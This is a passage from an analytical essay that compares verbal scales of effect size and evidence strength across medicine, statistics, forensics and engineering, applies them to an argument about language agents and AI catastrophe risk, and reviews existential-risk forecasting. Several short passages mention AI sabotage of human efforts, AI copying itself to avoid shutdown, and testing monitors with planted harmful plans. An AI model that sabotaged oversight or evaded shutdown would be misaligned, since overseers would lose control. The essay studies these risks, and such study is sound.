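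Reviewers can raise that low rating if the effect is big enough. In GRADE, an effect is "large" if the risk in one group is less than half or more than twice the risk in the other, and reviewers then consider moving the evidence up one level. An effect is "very large" if the risk is less than a fifth or more than five times the risk in the other group, and they then consider moving it up two. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, which justifies moving the evidence up one level.

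These cut-offs exist because of confounding, where a hidden third factor produces a false association. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer. The real cause was smoking, and smokers drank more coffee. Suppose smoking triples the risk of a cancer and coffee does nothing. If 60% of coffee drinkers smoke and 30% of other people do, coffee drinkers will have 1.4 times the risk of the others. Even if every coffee drinker smoked, the ratio would be only 1.9. A hidden cause has to be both strong and very unevenly spread to produce a false doubling, and Guyatt and colleagues cite modelling studies that found this unlikely.

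"Large" in this part of GRADE therefore describes an effect too big for confounding to explain easily, whether or not the effect is important. A drug that cuts a one-in-a-million risk to a tenth of that has a very large effect in this sense but helps almost nobody. The cut-off for "large" is a halving, which is "moderate" in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's first mapping and "very substantial" in their second.

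### Thresholds for importance

GRADE has a separate scale for how much an effect matters, with the grades trivial, small, moderate and large. For years, guideline panels applied these words inconsistently and seldom explained their choices. Wiercioch, Morgano and colleagues (2025), in *GRADE Guidance*, give two ways to set the boundaries between grades. A panel can calculate them from a formula or ask decision-makers where they would draw the lines.

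Suzumura, Jahn and colleagues (2026) set out the formulas in *Decision thresholds for benefit-risk judgments*. The formulas depend on the outcome's disutility, *d*, which is 0 for full health and 1 for death. They give absolute differences in risk, shown here as cases per 1,000 people. The last column applies them to death.

| Boundary | Formula | Deep vein thrombosis (*d* = 0.42) | Bleeding in the skull (*d* = 0.88) | Death (*d* = 1) |
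|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial to small | 0.073 − 0.061*d* | 47 | 19 | 12 |
| Small to moderate | 0.180 − 0.146*d* | 119 | 52 | 34 |
| Moderate to large | 0.338 − 0.271*d* | 224 | 100 | 67 |

A treatment that prevents 70 cases of thrombosis per 1,000 people has a small benefit. If it also causes 70 extra cases of bleeding in the skull per 1,000, the harm is moderate rather than small, because bleeding in the skull is a worse outcome than thrombosis.

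The coefficients come from an experiment by Morgano, Wiercioch and colleagues (2025), *Defining decision thresholds for judgments on health benefits and harms*. They randomly assigned case scenarios to clinicians, researchers, patient representatives and members of the public, and asked which absolute differences in risk they would call small or moderate. Of the 409 people randomised, 288 rated at least one scenario. The researchers then checked the thresholds against past judgements by real guideline panels. This is close to the missing experiment on what people mean by a "very substantial" reduction, but it asked about absolute differences instead of factors.

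Suzumura and colleagues advise asking experts to set thresholds before they see how well the treatment worked. Otherwise, a panel that likes a treatment could set the threshold for "large" just below that treatment's result. Someone choosing a factor for "very substantial" could likewise fix it before multiplying anything.

Other users of GRADE have set different thresholds. *European Network for Optimization of Veterinary Antimicrobial Therapy (ENOVAT) guidelines*, which covers lung disease in cattle, sets them at 200, 250 and 300 animals per 1,000, after telephone interviews with vets and cattle producers in five countries. Preventing 150 cases per 1,000 would be a moderate benefit for thrombosis in people but a trivial one for lung disease in cattle.

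For outcomes that people score on a scale instead of counting, such as symptoms, *Comparison between as-needed versus regular treatment for allergic rhinitis* uses differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations. If patients' symptom scores have a standard deviation of ten points, an average improvement of five points is 0.5 standard deviations, which counts as moderate.

The GRADE thresholds are absolute, so applying them to the language-agent case gives very different results from either mapping. With *d* = 1, the reduction prevents 98 catastrophes per 1,000 futures under the first mapping and 80 under the second, both of which count as "large". But if the baseline is the 0.29% implied by the superforecasters' medians, even eliminating the risk prevents only 2.9 per 1,000, which counts as "trivial". No reduction from a baseline below 1.2% could count as even small. That may be sensible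 for choosing one patient's treatment, but hardly anyone would call a 1% chance of human extinction trivial.

### Grades for evidence

Statisticians grade Bayes factors instead of changes in risk. The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys devised the best-known scale, dividing it at half-powers of ten. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, merged two of his grades for simplicity and then proposed their own version.

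| Grade | Jeffreys, simplified | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|
| "Not worth more than a bare mention" | 1 to 3.2 | 1 to 3 |
| "Substantial" (Jeffreys) or "positive" (Kass and Raftery) | 3.2 to 10 | 3 to 20 |
| "Strong" | 10 to 100 | 20 to 150 |
| "Decisive" (Jeffreys) or "very strong" (Kass and Raftery) | over 100 | over 150 |

Kass and Raftery present these grades as a rough description of what scientists expect of evidence, not as a calibration. Probability already has a meaningful scale, which comes from betting. The right standard also depends on the setting. They cite the forensic scientist Ian Evett, who argued that for forensic evidence alone to settle a criminal trial, the final odds of guilt should be at least 1,000 to 1, not the 100 to 1 that Jeffreys's top grade might suggest.

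Even the label for a fixed range can change. In 2014 the psychologists Michael Lee and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers thought "substantial" sounded too decisive for the range from 3 to 10. They renamed it "moderate", as Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* records. Textbooks therefore use both words for the same strength of evidence, whereas Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use them for quite different amounts.

### Forensic scales

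A forensic scientist who compares a shoeprint with a suspect's shoe works out how probable the match would be if that shoe had made the print, and how probable it would be if another shoe had. The ratio of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio, which is a Bayes factor. Many laboratories translate it into words. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, trace the practice to a 1987 proposal by Evett, who took the idea from Jeffreys.

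In 2009 the British and Irish Association of Forensic Science Providers published a scale in which ratios up to 10 give "weak or limited" support and ratios from 10 to 100 give "moderate" support. "Moderately strong" runs from 100 to 1,000 and "strong" from 1,000 to 10,000, with two more grades above that. Lee and Wagenmakers' "moderate" range ends at 10, where the forensic one begins, so "moderate" means stronger evidence on the forensic scale.

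Forensic scales have to reach higher because a DNA match can give a likelihood ratio of a billion, although ratios for glass, fibres or paint rarely exceed 10,000. Marquis and colleagues chose steps of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 for their laboratory, so ratios of 10,000 and a billion both get the top grade. They recommend that experts never report the word without the number.

Another reason they give for keeping the number is that verbal ratings cannot be multiplied. Suppose a print and a paint flake each give moderate support for the same claim, and the two findings are independent. Their combined likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, which means moderately strong or strong support. A court that hears only "moderate" twice cannot tell which, and may well think that the combined support is still moderate.

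The words also describe the strength of the findings, not the probability of the suspect's guilt. Suppose a print is 5,000 times as probable if the suspect's shoe made it as if another shoe did, which counts as strong support. If the odds that the suspect's shoe made it were 1 to 50,000 before anyone saw the print, they are now 1 to 10, so another shoe still very probably made it. Lawyers can miss this distinction. Marquis and colleagues describe a study in which none of the lawyers noticed that one of the verbal scales they were shown wrongly graded the claims instead of the findings.

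Kristy Martire and colleagues tested how potential jurors use these expressions in two experiments in 2013, with 494 and 411 participants. Participants read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert gave the strength of forensic evidence in words or numbers. They changed their minds much less than Bayes' theorem would require. When the evidence gave weak support for guilt, many became *less* confident that the defendant was guilty, especially if the expert had used words. They may have reasoned that an expert with stronger evidence would have mentioned it. A writer who calls a reduction in risk "slight" could be misread in the same way.

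Champod, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, note that ambiguous wording has contributed to miscarriages of justice. Their model report on a shoeprint says that the findings "strongly support" a conclusion, then defines that phrase in the next sentence.

The table applies all three scales to the language-agent case, treating each reduction as an update on evidence.

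| Change | Bayes factor needed | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Forensic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, 0.40 to 0.04 (first mapping) | 16 | strong | positive | moderate |
| Difficulty, 0.40 to 0.20 (second mapping) | 2.7 | bare mention | bare mention | weak |
| Power-seeking, 0.65 to 0.325 (first mapping) | 3.9 | substantial | positive | weak |
| Whole risk, 9.88% to 0.049% (first mapping) | 222 | decisive | very strong | moderately strong |
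| Whole risk, 9.88% to 1.85% (second mapping) | 5.8 | substantial | positive | weak |

Under the second mapping, a "very substantial" reduction in the difficulty premise requires only evidence that Jeffreys thought barely worth mentioning. His "substantial" begins at a factor of 3.2, so his usage counts against the halving convention when the words describe evidence, but not when they describe a safeguard that prevents half of all accidents.

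### Credits for layers of protection

Engineers usually grade safeguards by powers of ten. The international standard IEC 61508 gives automatic safety systems a "safety integrity level" from 1 to 4. For a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shut-off, level 1 means it fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100 when needed, so it divides the risk by between 10 and 100. Each higher level adds another factor of ten, so level 4 divides the risk by between 10,000 and 100,000. Aviation standards can be stricter still, and require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour.

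Chemical engineers use a related method, layer-of-protection analysis, to decide how many safeguards a plant needs. They estimate how often something will start an accident, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. An ordinary safeguard, such as an operator who responds to an alarm, is typically credited with reducing the risk tenfold. To get any credit, a safeguard must be able to stop the accident by itself, be independent of the original fault and the other safeguards, and be auditable, meaning that someone can test it and document how well it works.

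For example, a tank's level controller might fail about once in ten years. The tank then overflows unless an operator responds to an alarm or a separate device shuts the inlet valve. If each of these safeguards fails one time in ten, the tank overflows once in 1,000 years. But if the alarm reads the same sensor as the controller, a stuck sensor disables both. The analyst then gives the alarm no credit, and the estimate becomes once in 100 years. This underrates the alarm, which would still help in some accidents, but the analyst prefers that to counting one sensor twice.

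Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's two "very substantial" reductions probably wouldn't qualify for two credits. Stating goals in words and reading an agent's plans both work only if the language model does what its text indicates, so both could fail together, much like safeguards that rely on the same stuck sensor. A strict analyst might give the two a single tenfold credit, and give none for the halving of power-seeking, which is too small to count as a layer. The risk would then be 0.988%, the same result as the paper's headline reduction of one order of magnitude. Readable plans better meet the auditability requirement, because people can plant harmful plans in an agent's memory and count how many the monitors catch.

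### Rules for dependence

Nuclear engineers have a method that gives a dependent safeguard partial credit, which is less crude than giving it none. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published it in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator, as part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The method covers cases where one human error makes another more likely. For example, a technician who forgets to reopen one valve after maintenance is much more likely than usual to forget the next one.

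An analyst starts with *N*, the probability that the second of two tasks fails when considered alone, and judges how closely that task depends on the first. Each level of dependence has a formula that gives the probability that the second task fails after the first has failed.

| Dependence | Probability of the second failure | Lowest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.05 |
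| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

Each formula is a weighted average of certain failure and independent failure. Low dependence, for example, gives a weight of 1/20 to the case where the cause of the first failure makes the second certain, and 19/20 to the case where the two are unrelated. The last column shows the limit as *N* approaches zero. However good the second safeguard is by itself, it can divide the risk by at most two with high dependence, seven with moderate dependence and 20 with low dependence. Swain and Guttmann chose these weights by judgement, so the formulas are also a convention, but they prevent people from multiplying large factors without limit.

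Applying the rule to language agents means treating each "very substantial" reduction as a safeguard. In the first mapping, each safeguard fails one time in ten, so *N* is 0.1. In the second, each fails half the time, so *N* is 0.5. The disempowerment safeguard matters only if the difficulty safeguard has already failed. The table applies the formulas to disempowerment and leaves the other two reductions unchanged.

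| Dependence of the disempowerment safeguard | First mapping: chance that it fails | Remaining risk | Second mapping: chance that it fails | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.049% | 0.50 | 1.85% |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.072% | 0.525 | 1.95% |
| Moderate | 0.229 | 0.11% | 0.571 | 2.12% |
| High | 0.55 | 0.27% | 0.75 | 2.78% |
| Complete | 1 | 0.49% | 1 | 3.71% |

High dependence seems about right, since both safeguards rely on the same language model. This assumption lowers the first mapping's total factor from 200 to 36 and the second's from 5.3 to 3.6, so the two results differ by a factor of about 10 instead of 37.5. As with incomplete coverage, a realistic limit on the larger factors makes the choice of convention matter less.

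Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could object that they already assumed the difficulty premise was true when they graded disempowerment, so applying THERP counts the dependence twice. But they do not discuss how that earlier failure would affect people's ability to detect dangerous agents.

### Calculating with orders of magnitude

If the factors are only rough powers of ten, it may be simpler to calculate with the powers alone. The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn published a formal system that can do this in 1988, now known as ranking theory. It gives each claim a rank, a whole number that measures how firmly a person disbelieves it. Rank 0 means that the person does not disbelieve it, and higher ranks mean stronger disbelief. A claim and its negation cannot both have a rank above 0, since nobody can consistently disbelieve both. The two main rules are

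rank(A and B) = rank(A) + rank(B given A)

rank(A or B) = the smaller of rank(A) and rank(B).

Spohn meant ranks to describe belief, not to approximate probabilities, but in the 1990s the computer scientists Moisés Goldszmidt and Judea Pearl developed a version in which rank *n* stands for a probability of the order of *ε*<sup>*n*</sup>, for some small number *ε*. If *ε* is a tenth, the first rule is the chain rule of probability in logarithms. The second holds because the most probable route usually accounts for most of the total. If a catastrophe can happen by one route with a probability of 0.5% and by another with a probability of 0.01%, the total is at most 0.51%, which is still rank 2.

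This works well for risks that a model leaves out. Suppose language agents cut the modelled risk to 0.05% but leave a 2% risk from other routes. The ranks are 3 and 1, so the total has rank 1, and further work on the modelled risk cannot change it. The second rule fails when many routes have similar probabilities. Ten separate routes of 0.5% each can add up to 5%, which is rank 1, but the rule still gives rank 2.

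Ranks work less well for middling probabilities. Any probability above 10% has rank 0, so all four of Carlsmith's premises have rank 0, and adding their ranks gives 0 for the conjunction. The actual product is 9.88%, just small enough for rank 1. Adding ranks therefore fails to show that four claims can each be quite likely but unlikely together. The second mapping reduces the product from 9.88% to 1.85%, but every premise stays at rank 0, so the method shows no reduction. The first mapping raises the difficulty and disempowerment premises to rank 1 each, for a total of 2, which corresponds to a risk between 0.1% and 1%. The true product is 0.049%.

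In 1994, Max Henrion and colleagues tested how much accuracy is lost by using such coarse numbers. They had a computer diagnose why a car would not start, using either ordinary probabilities or ranks. The ranks identified the true fault as well as the probabilities did when each fault's starting probability was below about 3%, but did significantly worse above that. Orders of magnitude are therefore good enough for diagnosing rare faults, but every one of Carlsmith's premises is far more probable than 3%.

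### Likelihood levels for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) propose in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that AI developers use methods from nuclear and aerospace engineering. An assessor imagines how a system could cause harm, breaks the scenario into steps, estimates the conditional probability of each step and combines these probabilities. The steps might be that the system has a dangerous capability, somebody misuses it, and harm follows. The assessor then places the result on a scale of likelihood levels for a fixed period, such as one or five years.

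Level 8 covers probabilities from 1 in 10 up to certainty, level 7 from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on in tenfold steps down to level 1, whose lower limit is 1 in 100 million. Level 0 is for events less likely than 1 in a trillion, and no level covers the probabilities between levels 0 and 1. Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would give a false impression of precision.

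The scale comes with familiar examples to help assessors judge these sizes, but some are in the wrong place. Rolling two sixes three times in a row is listed at level 6, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the true chance is 1 in 46,656, which belongs two levels lower. The scale also lists a straight flush in poker as more likely than four of a kind, though in a five-card deal a straight flush is more than ten times rarer. An assessor who relied on these examples could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which is as large as the first mapping's factor for "very substantial".

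On this scale, Carlsmith's 9.88% and the second mapping's 1.85% are both at level 7, and the first mapping's 0.049% is at level 5. The assessor then combines likelihood with severity, which has six levels, the lowest starting at one death and the highest at 500 million. A table converts each pair of levels into an overall risk level from 0 to 9. For the most severe harms, likelihood level 7 gives a risk level of 9 and likelihood level 5 gives 8. Dividing the risk of human disempowerment by 200 therefore lowers the final score by one point, and dividing it by 5.3 does not change the score.

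When an assessment covers several scenarios, the report card shows the highest risk level among them. This is the ranking-theory rule for "or", and it has the same weakness. A system with ten separate routes to catastrophe at likelihood level 6 gets the same score as a system with one, although its total risk could be ten times as high. Teams whose members still disagree after discussion also take the highest estimate. This is reasonable for avoiding underestimates of a danger, but the result is a cautious upper figure instead of a best guess.

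AI companies mostly describe risk in words. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage human efforts in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". It used nearly the same phrase for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 and gave no probability in either report. A reader could reasonably take the phrase to mean one in a hundred or one in a million, which are four levels apart on the scale for AI.

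OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* gives numbers for severity but not for likelihood. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before the company releases a highly capable model, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The framework gives no factor for "sufficiently", so an outsider cannot calculate how much risk may remain. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise company frameworks in general for lacking numerical thresholds, which lets companies interpret their own rules loosely. Vague wording keeps a company from committing to a figure it cannot support, but it also means nobody can check later whether a safeguard reduced the risk as much as the company expected.

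### "Moderate" and "large" compared

The table lists the values for "moderate" and "large", or for the closest word on each scale. It leaves out safety integrity levels and the AI likelihood levels, which use numbers instead of words.

| Scale | What it measures | "Moderate" | "Large" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mapping | Factor by which a probability falls | 2 | 10 ("very substantial") |
| Second mapping | Factor by which a probability falls | 1.33 | 2 ("very substantial") |
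| GRADE, trust in an effect | Ratio of risks between groups | no such grade | over 2; "very large" over 5 |
| GRADE, thrombosis | Change in cases per 1,000 people | 119 to 224 | over 224 |
| GRADE, bleeding in the skull | Change in cases per 1,000 people | 52 to 100 | over 100 |
| Cattle medicine | Change in cases per 1,000 animals | 250 to 300 | over 300 |
| Symptom scores | Difference in standard deviations | 0.5 to 0.8 | over 0.8 |
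| Jeffreys, simplified | Bayes factor | 3.2 to 10 ("substantial") | 10 to 100 ("strong") |
| Lee and Wagenmakers | Bayes factor | 3 to 10 | 10 to 30 ("strong") |
| Kass and Raftery | Bayes factor | 3 to 20 ("positive") | 20 to 150 ("strong") |
| Forensic science | Likelihood ratio | 10 to 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 ("strong") |
| THERP | Chance of a second failure after a first | at least 1 in 7 | at least 1 in 2 ("high") |

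## Why probabilities are hard to assign under deep uncertainty

An engineer who estimates that an alarm reduces risk tenfold can look up how often such alarms fail. There is no similar record for the end of human control over AI, so every number in the language-agent case is based on judgement.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for chances that people can calculate or measure, such as those of a roulette wheel or of house fires in a well-insured town, and "uncertainty" for chances they cannot measure, such as the prospects of a new kind of business. In a treatise on probability published the same year, John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. In 1937 he wrote "We simply do not know" about examples such as the price of copper twenty years ahead.

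In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined deep uncertainty as a condition in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a situation, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. To plan in such cases, Lempert and colleagues use a computer to test plans against many combinations of assumptions and look for a plan that does tolerably well in nearly all of them.

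### No agreed reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. A car insurer might use drivers in the same city, then narrow the set by age and type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that choosing a reference class always takes some judgement. The choice matters little for car accidents, where a different data set might change the estimate by 20%, but it matters more in politics. Forecasters asking in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could count failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions, and each count gives a different frequency.

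Estimates can differ widely even when the data are good. The Moon's craters show how often large rocks arrive, and the scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used them to put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million, 300 times as high.

People disagree about what kind of event to count when estimating the probability of the disempowerment premise. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which gives a probability near zero. The people who were concerned started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did to large mammals on most continents,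 which gives a high probability. Counting more cases would not settle the matter, because the two groups disagree about which features of AGI are important.

The harm AI has done so far is not a reliable basis for estimating extinction risk. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

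### No settled model

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but astronomers have seen thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. They also use data from nuclear tests to help work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting estimates because the system is purely physical.

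The difficulty premise has no such model behind it. People have tried to predict how much computing power AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain, but those comparisons help estimate when AGI will arrive, not how hard it will be to make safe. Carlsmith reached his 40% by weighing considerations against one another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents would make the problem easier because designers can state goals in words. This gives the direction of the change, but estimating its size would require a theory relating how people specify goals to the rate at which safe designs fail, and nobody has one.

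A comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a further problem for any claim of risk reduction, which is choosing the baseline. For an asteroid, the natural baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making them useful, so it is hard to say what AI development without any safety work would look like. A reduction factor for language agents compares the world with and without them, so whoever estimates it has to imagine what developers would have built instead.

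### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The power-seeking premise is about inputs that AGI systems will receive after people start using them. No one can list those inputs in advance, and they would include situations that the systems themselves create.

Some estimates include a figure for what the estimator has failed to think of. Ord gave unforeseen dangers of human origin a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) calls this figure surprisingly high but takes no firm view of what it should be instead. It is hard to see what evidence could support one figure over another. Narayanan and Kapoor write that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong. The chance of a flawed argument, which sets a lower limit on the first mapping's result, is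 a guess of the same kind.

Surprises can also be good. Carlsmith did not specifically account for language agents in his 2021 estimates, and other helpful inventions may follow. Unknown outcomes are therefore a reason to widen a range in both directions.

### No feedback

Weather forecasters learn from their mistakes because they find out the next day whether it rained. If the catastrophe premise comes true, nobody will be able to score forecasts of it, and if humanity survives, that will be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Surviving AGI once would favour the first mapping's 0.049% over the second mapping's 1.85% by a Bayes factor of only 1.02, less than a tenth of a deciban. Even if the second figure were correct, humanity would have about a 5% chance of surviving 160 such events in a row.

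A forecaster's record on other questions is poor evidence that their estimates of tiny risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but answers 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The two answer different sets of questions, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. For the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring better, each must answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score. So a forecaster could overstate every tiny risk, and nobody could detect it from a record of realistic length.

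These enormous numbers depend on the set-up, in which only one question in a hundred has a probability below 1% and luck on the other 99 hides the difference between the forecasters. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough to tell them apart on the logarithmic score. Researchers could run that test on rare events that happen somewhere every day, but they would then have to assume that skill at judging rare accidents carries over to judging AI.

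The lack of feedback may also affect how people reason. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

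The most thorough attempt to collect such forecasts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change and biology. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. Since nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the institute rewarded participants for predicting the others' answers.

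Hadshar and the institute report the results on AI. The last two rows come from a post-tournament survey that only some participants answered.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
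| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The groups come closest on the question that most resembles Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's baseline, which takes AGI for granted and sets no date. Their 9.88% is higher than both answers in the last row, but it also covers catastrophes that leave people alive. (A separate panel of superforecasters, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave 6% for an existential catastrophe on the same assumption.)

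Medians leave out much of the disagreement. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. These differ by a factor of 48, which is larger than the gap between the two mappings.

Months of discussion changed the forecasts rather little. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 went from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the experts' from 6% to 3%. The gap fell by about half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Ezra Karger, an economist who led the research, doubts that persuasion explains even this much, because the news about AI was changing at the same time.

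By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%, on four measures: three language-model benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts' errors were larger. Over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. On average, the members of each group did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

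Participants who did well on the short-range questions were as worried about the long run as those who did badly, so the results also don't show whom to trust about extinction. The superforecasters' errors about AI progress are a reason to distrust them on Carlsmith's first premise, which concerns whether people can build the systems. Those errors are much weaker evidence about the premises on difficulty and disempowerment, whose probabilities Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lowered.

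### Percentages and "1 in X"

The public's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites its earlier survey of Americans, in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The tournament's organisers also surveyed the public and got a median of 2%.

The organisers then asked the same people the question in a different form. They listed some unlikely events with their probabilities, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

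Karger confirms these figures in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), but the effect cannot be attributed to odds alone, because the list of examples was also new. When the organisers removed the lowest examples in a later survey, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have been using whatever number was available to mean "extremely unlikely", which is the reverse of the problem of translating words into factors.

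Examples can also make an answer more accurate. In the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but it illustrates why researchers can't assume that the lower answers in the survey were the distorted ones.

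At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. The effect would probably be smaller in these groups, because they are used to probabilities and many had settled views. Even an effect one hundredth as large, a factor of 6,000, would far exceed the 37.5-fold gap between the two mappings.

### Eight weeks of argument

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people disagree about AI because they haven't heard each other out. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours reading, writing and talking, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

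The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the discussion.

They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to one of these top questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

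Yet the groups gave almost the same probability, 90% and 88%, that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their estimates of the chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were also fairly close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. But the sceptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group expected this in about 2045. Much of the gap is therefore about timing, and forecasts for a fixed date make people look further apart than they are.

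The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help much in predicting the future. Anyone who shares that doubt will distrust both Carlsmith's baseline and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's reductions, whichever factors they choose.

### The case for rough numbers

Carlsmith acknowledges that people are bad at predicting events decades away, but thinks they can do better than "brute agnosticism". Anyone who tries to influence the future is already betting on how it will go, even without stating a forecast. A government that spends nothing on AI safety, for example, acts as if the risk were small.

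His other reason is that words are vague, and he cites Ord on this point. Rodriguez points out that someone who calls AI risk "high" could mean 2%, which is high given the stakes, or 40%, or 80%.

Carlsmith and Ord both caution against putting much trust in their figures. Carlsmith says that the whole picture strikes him as "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses it with already worry about it. Ord says that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. His 1 in 10 for AI could therefore be anything from about 3% to 30%, a range of one order of magnitude, which is as large as the "very substantial" reduction in the first mapping. MichaelA thinks that even claiming the right order of magnitude may be too much, and that doubt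 about it can be reasonable even after years of study.

Forecasters have assigned useful probabilities to some events that looked unique. In December 2021, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast was 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. But this question covered only about a year, news arrived every day, and the forecasters had records on many similar questions. All of this is much less true of the premises about AGI.

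### The case against using them in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to their use in research or as a guide for a private company. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's opinion is not such a reason. Restricting the release of open AI models, for example, would deprive people of definite benefits in order to reduce a risk that nobody can demonstrate.

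They suspect that published estimates are too high as well. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0 to something that then happens, but only a small one to someone who says 1% instead of one in a million.

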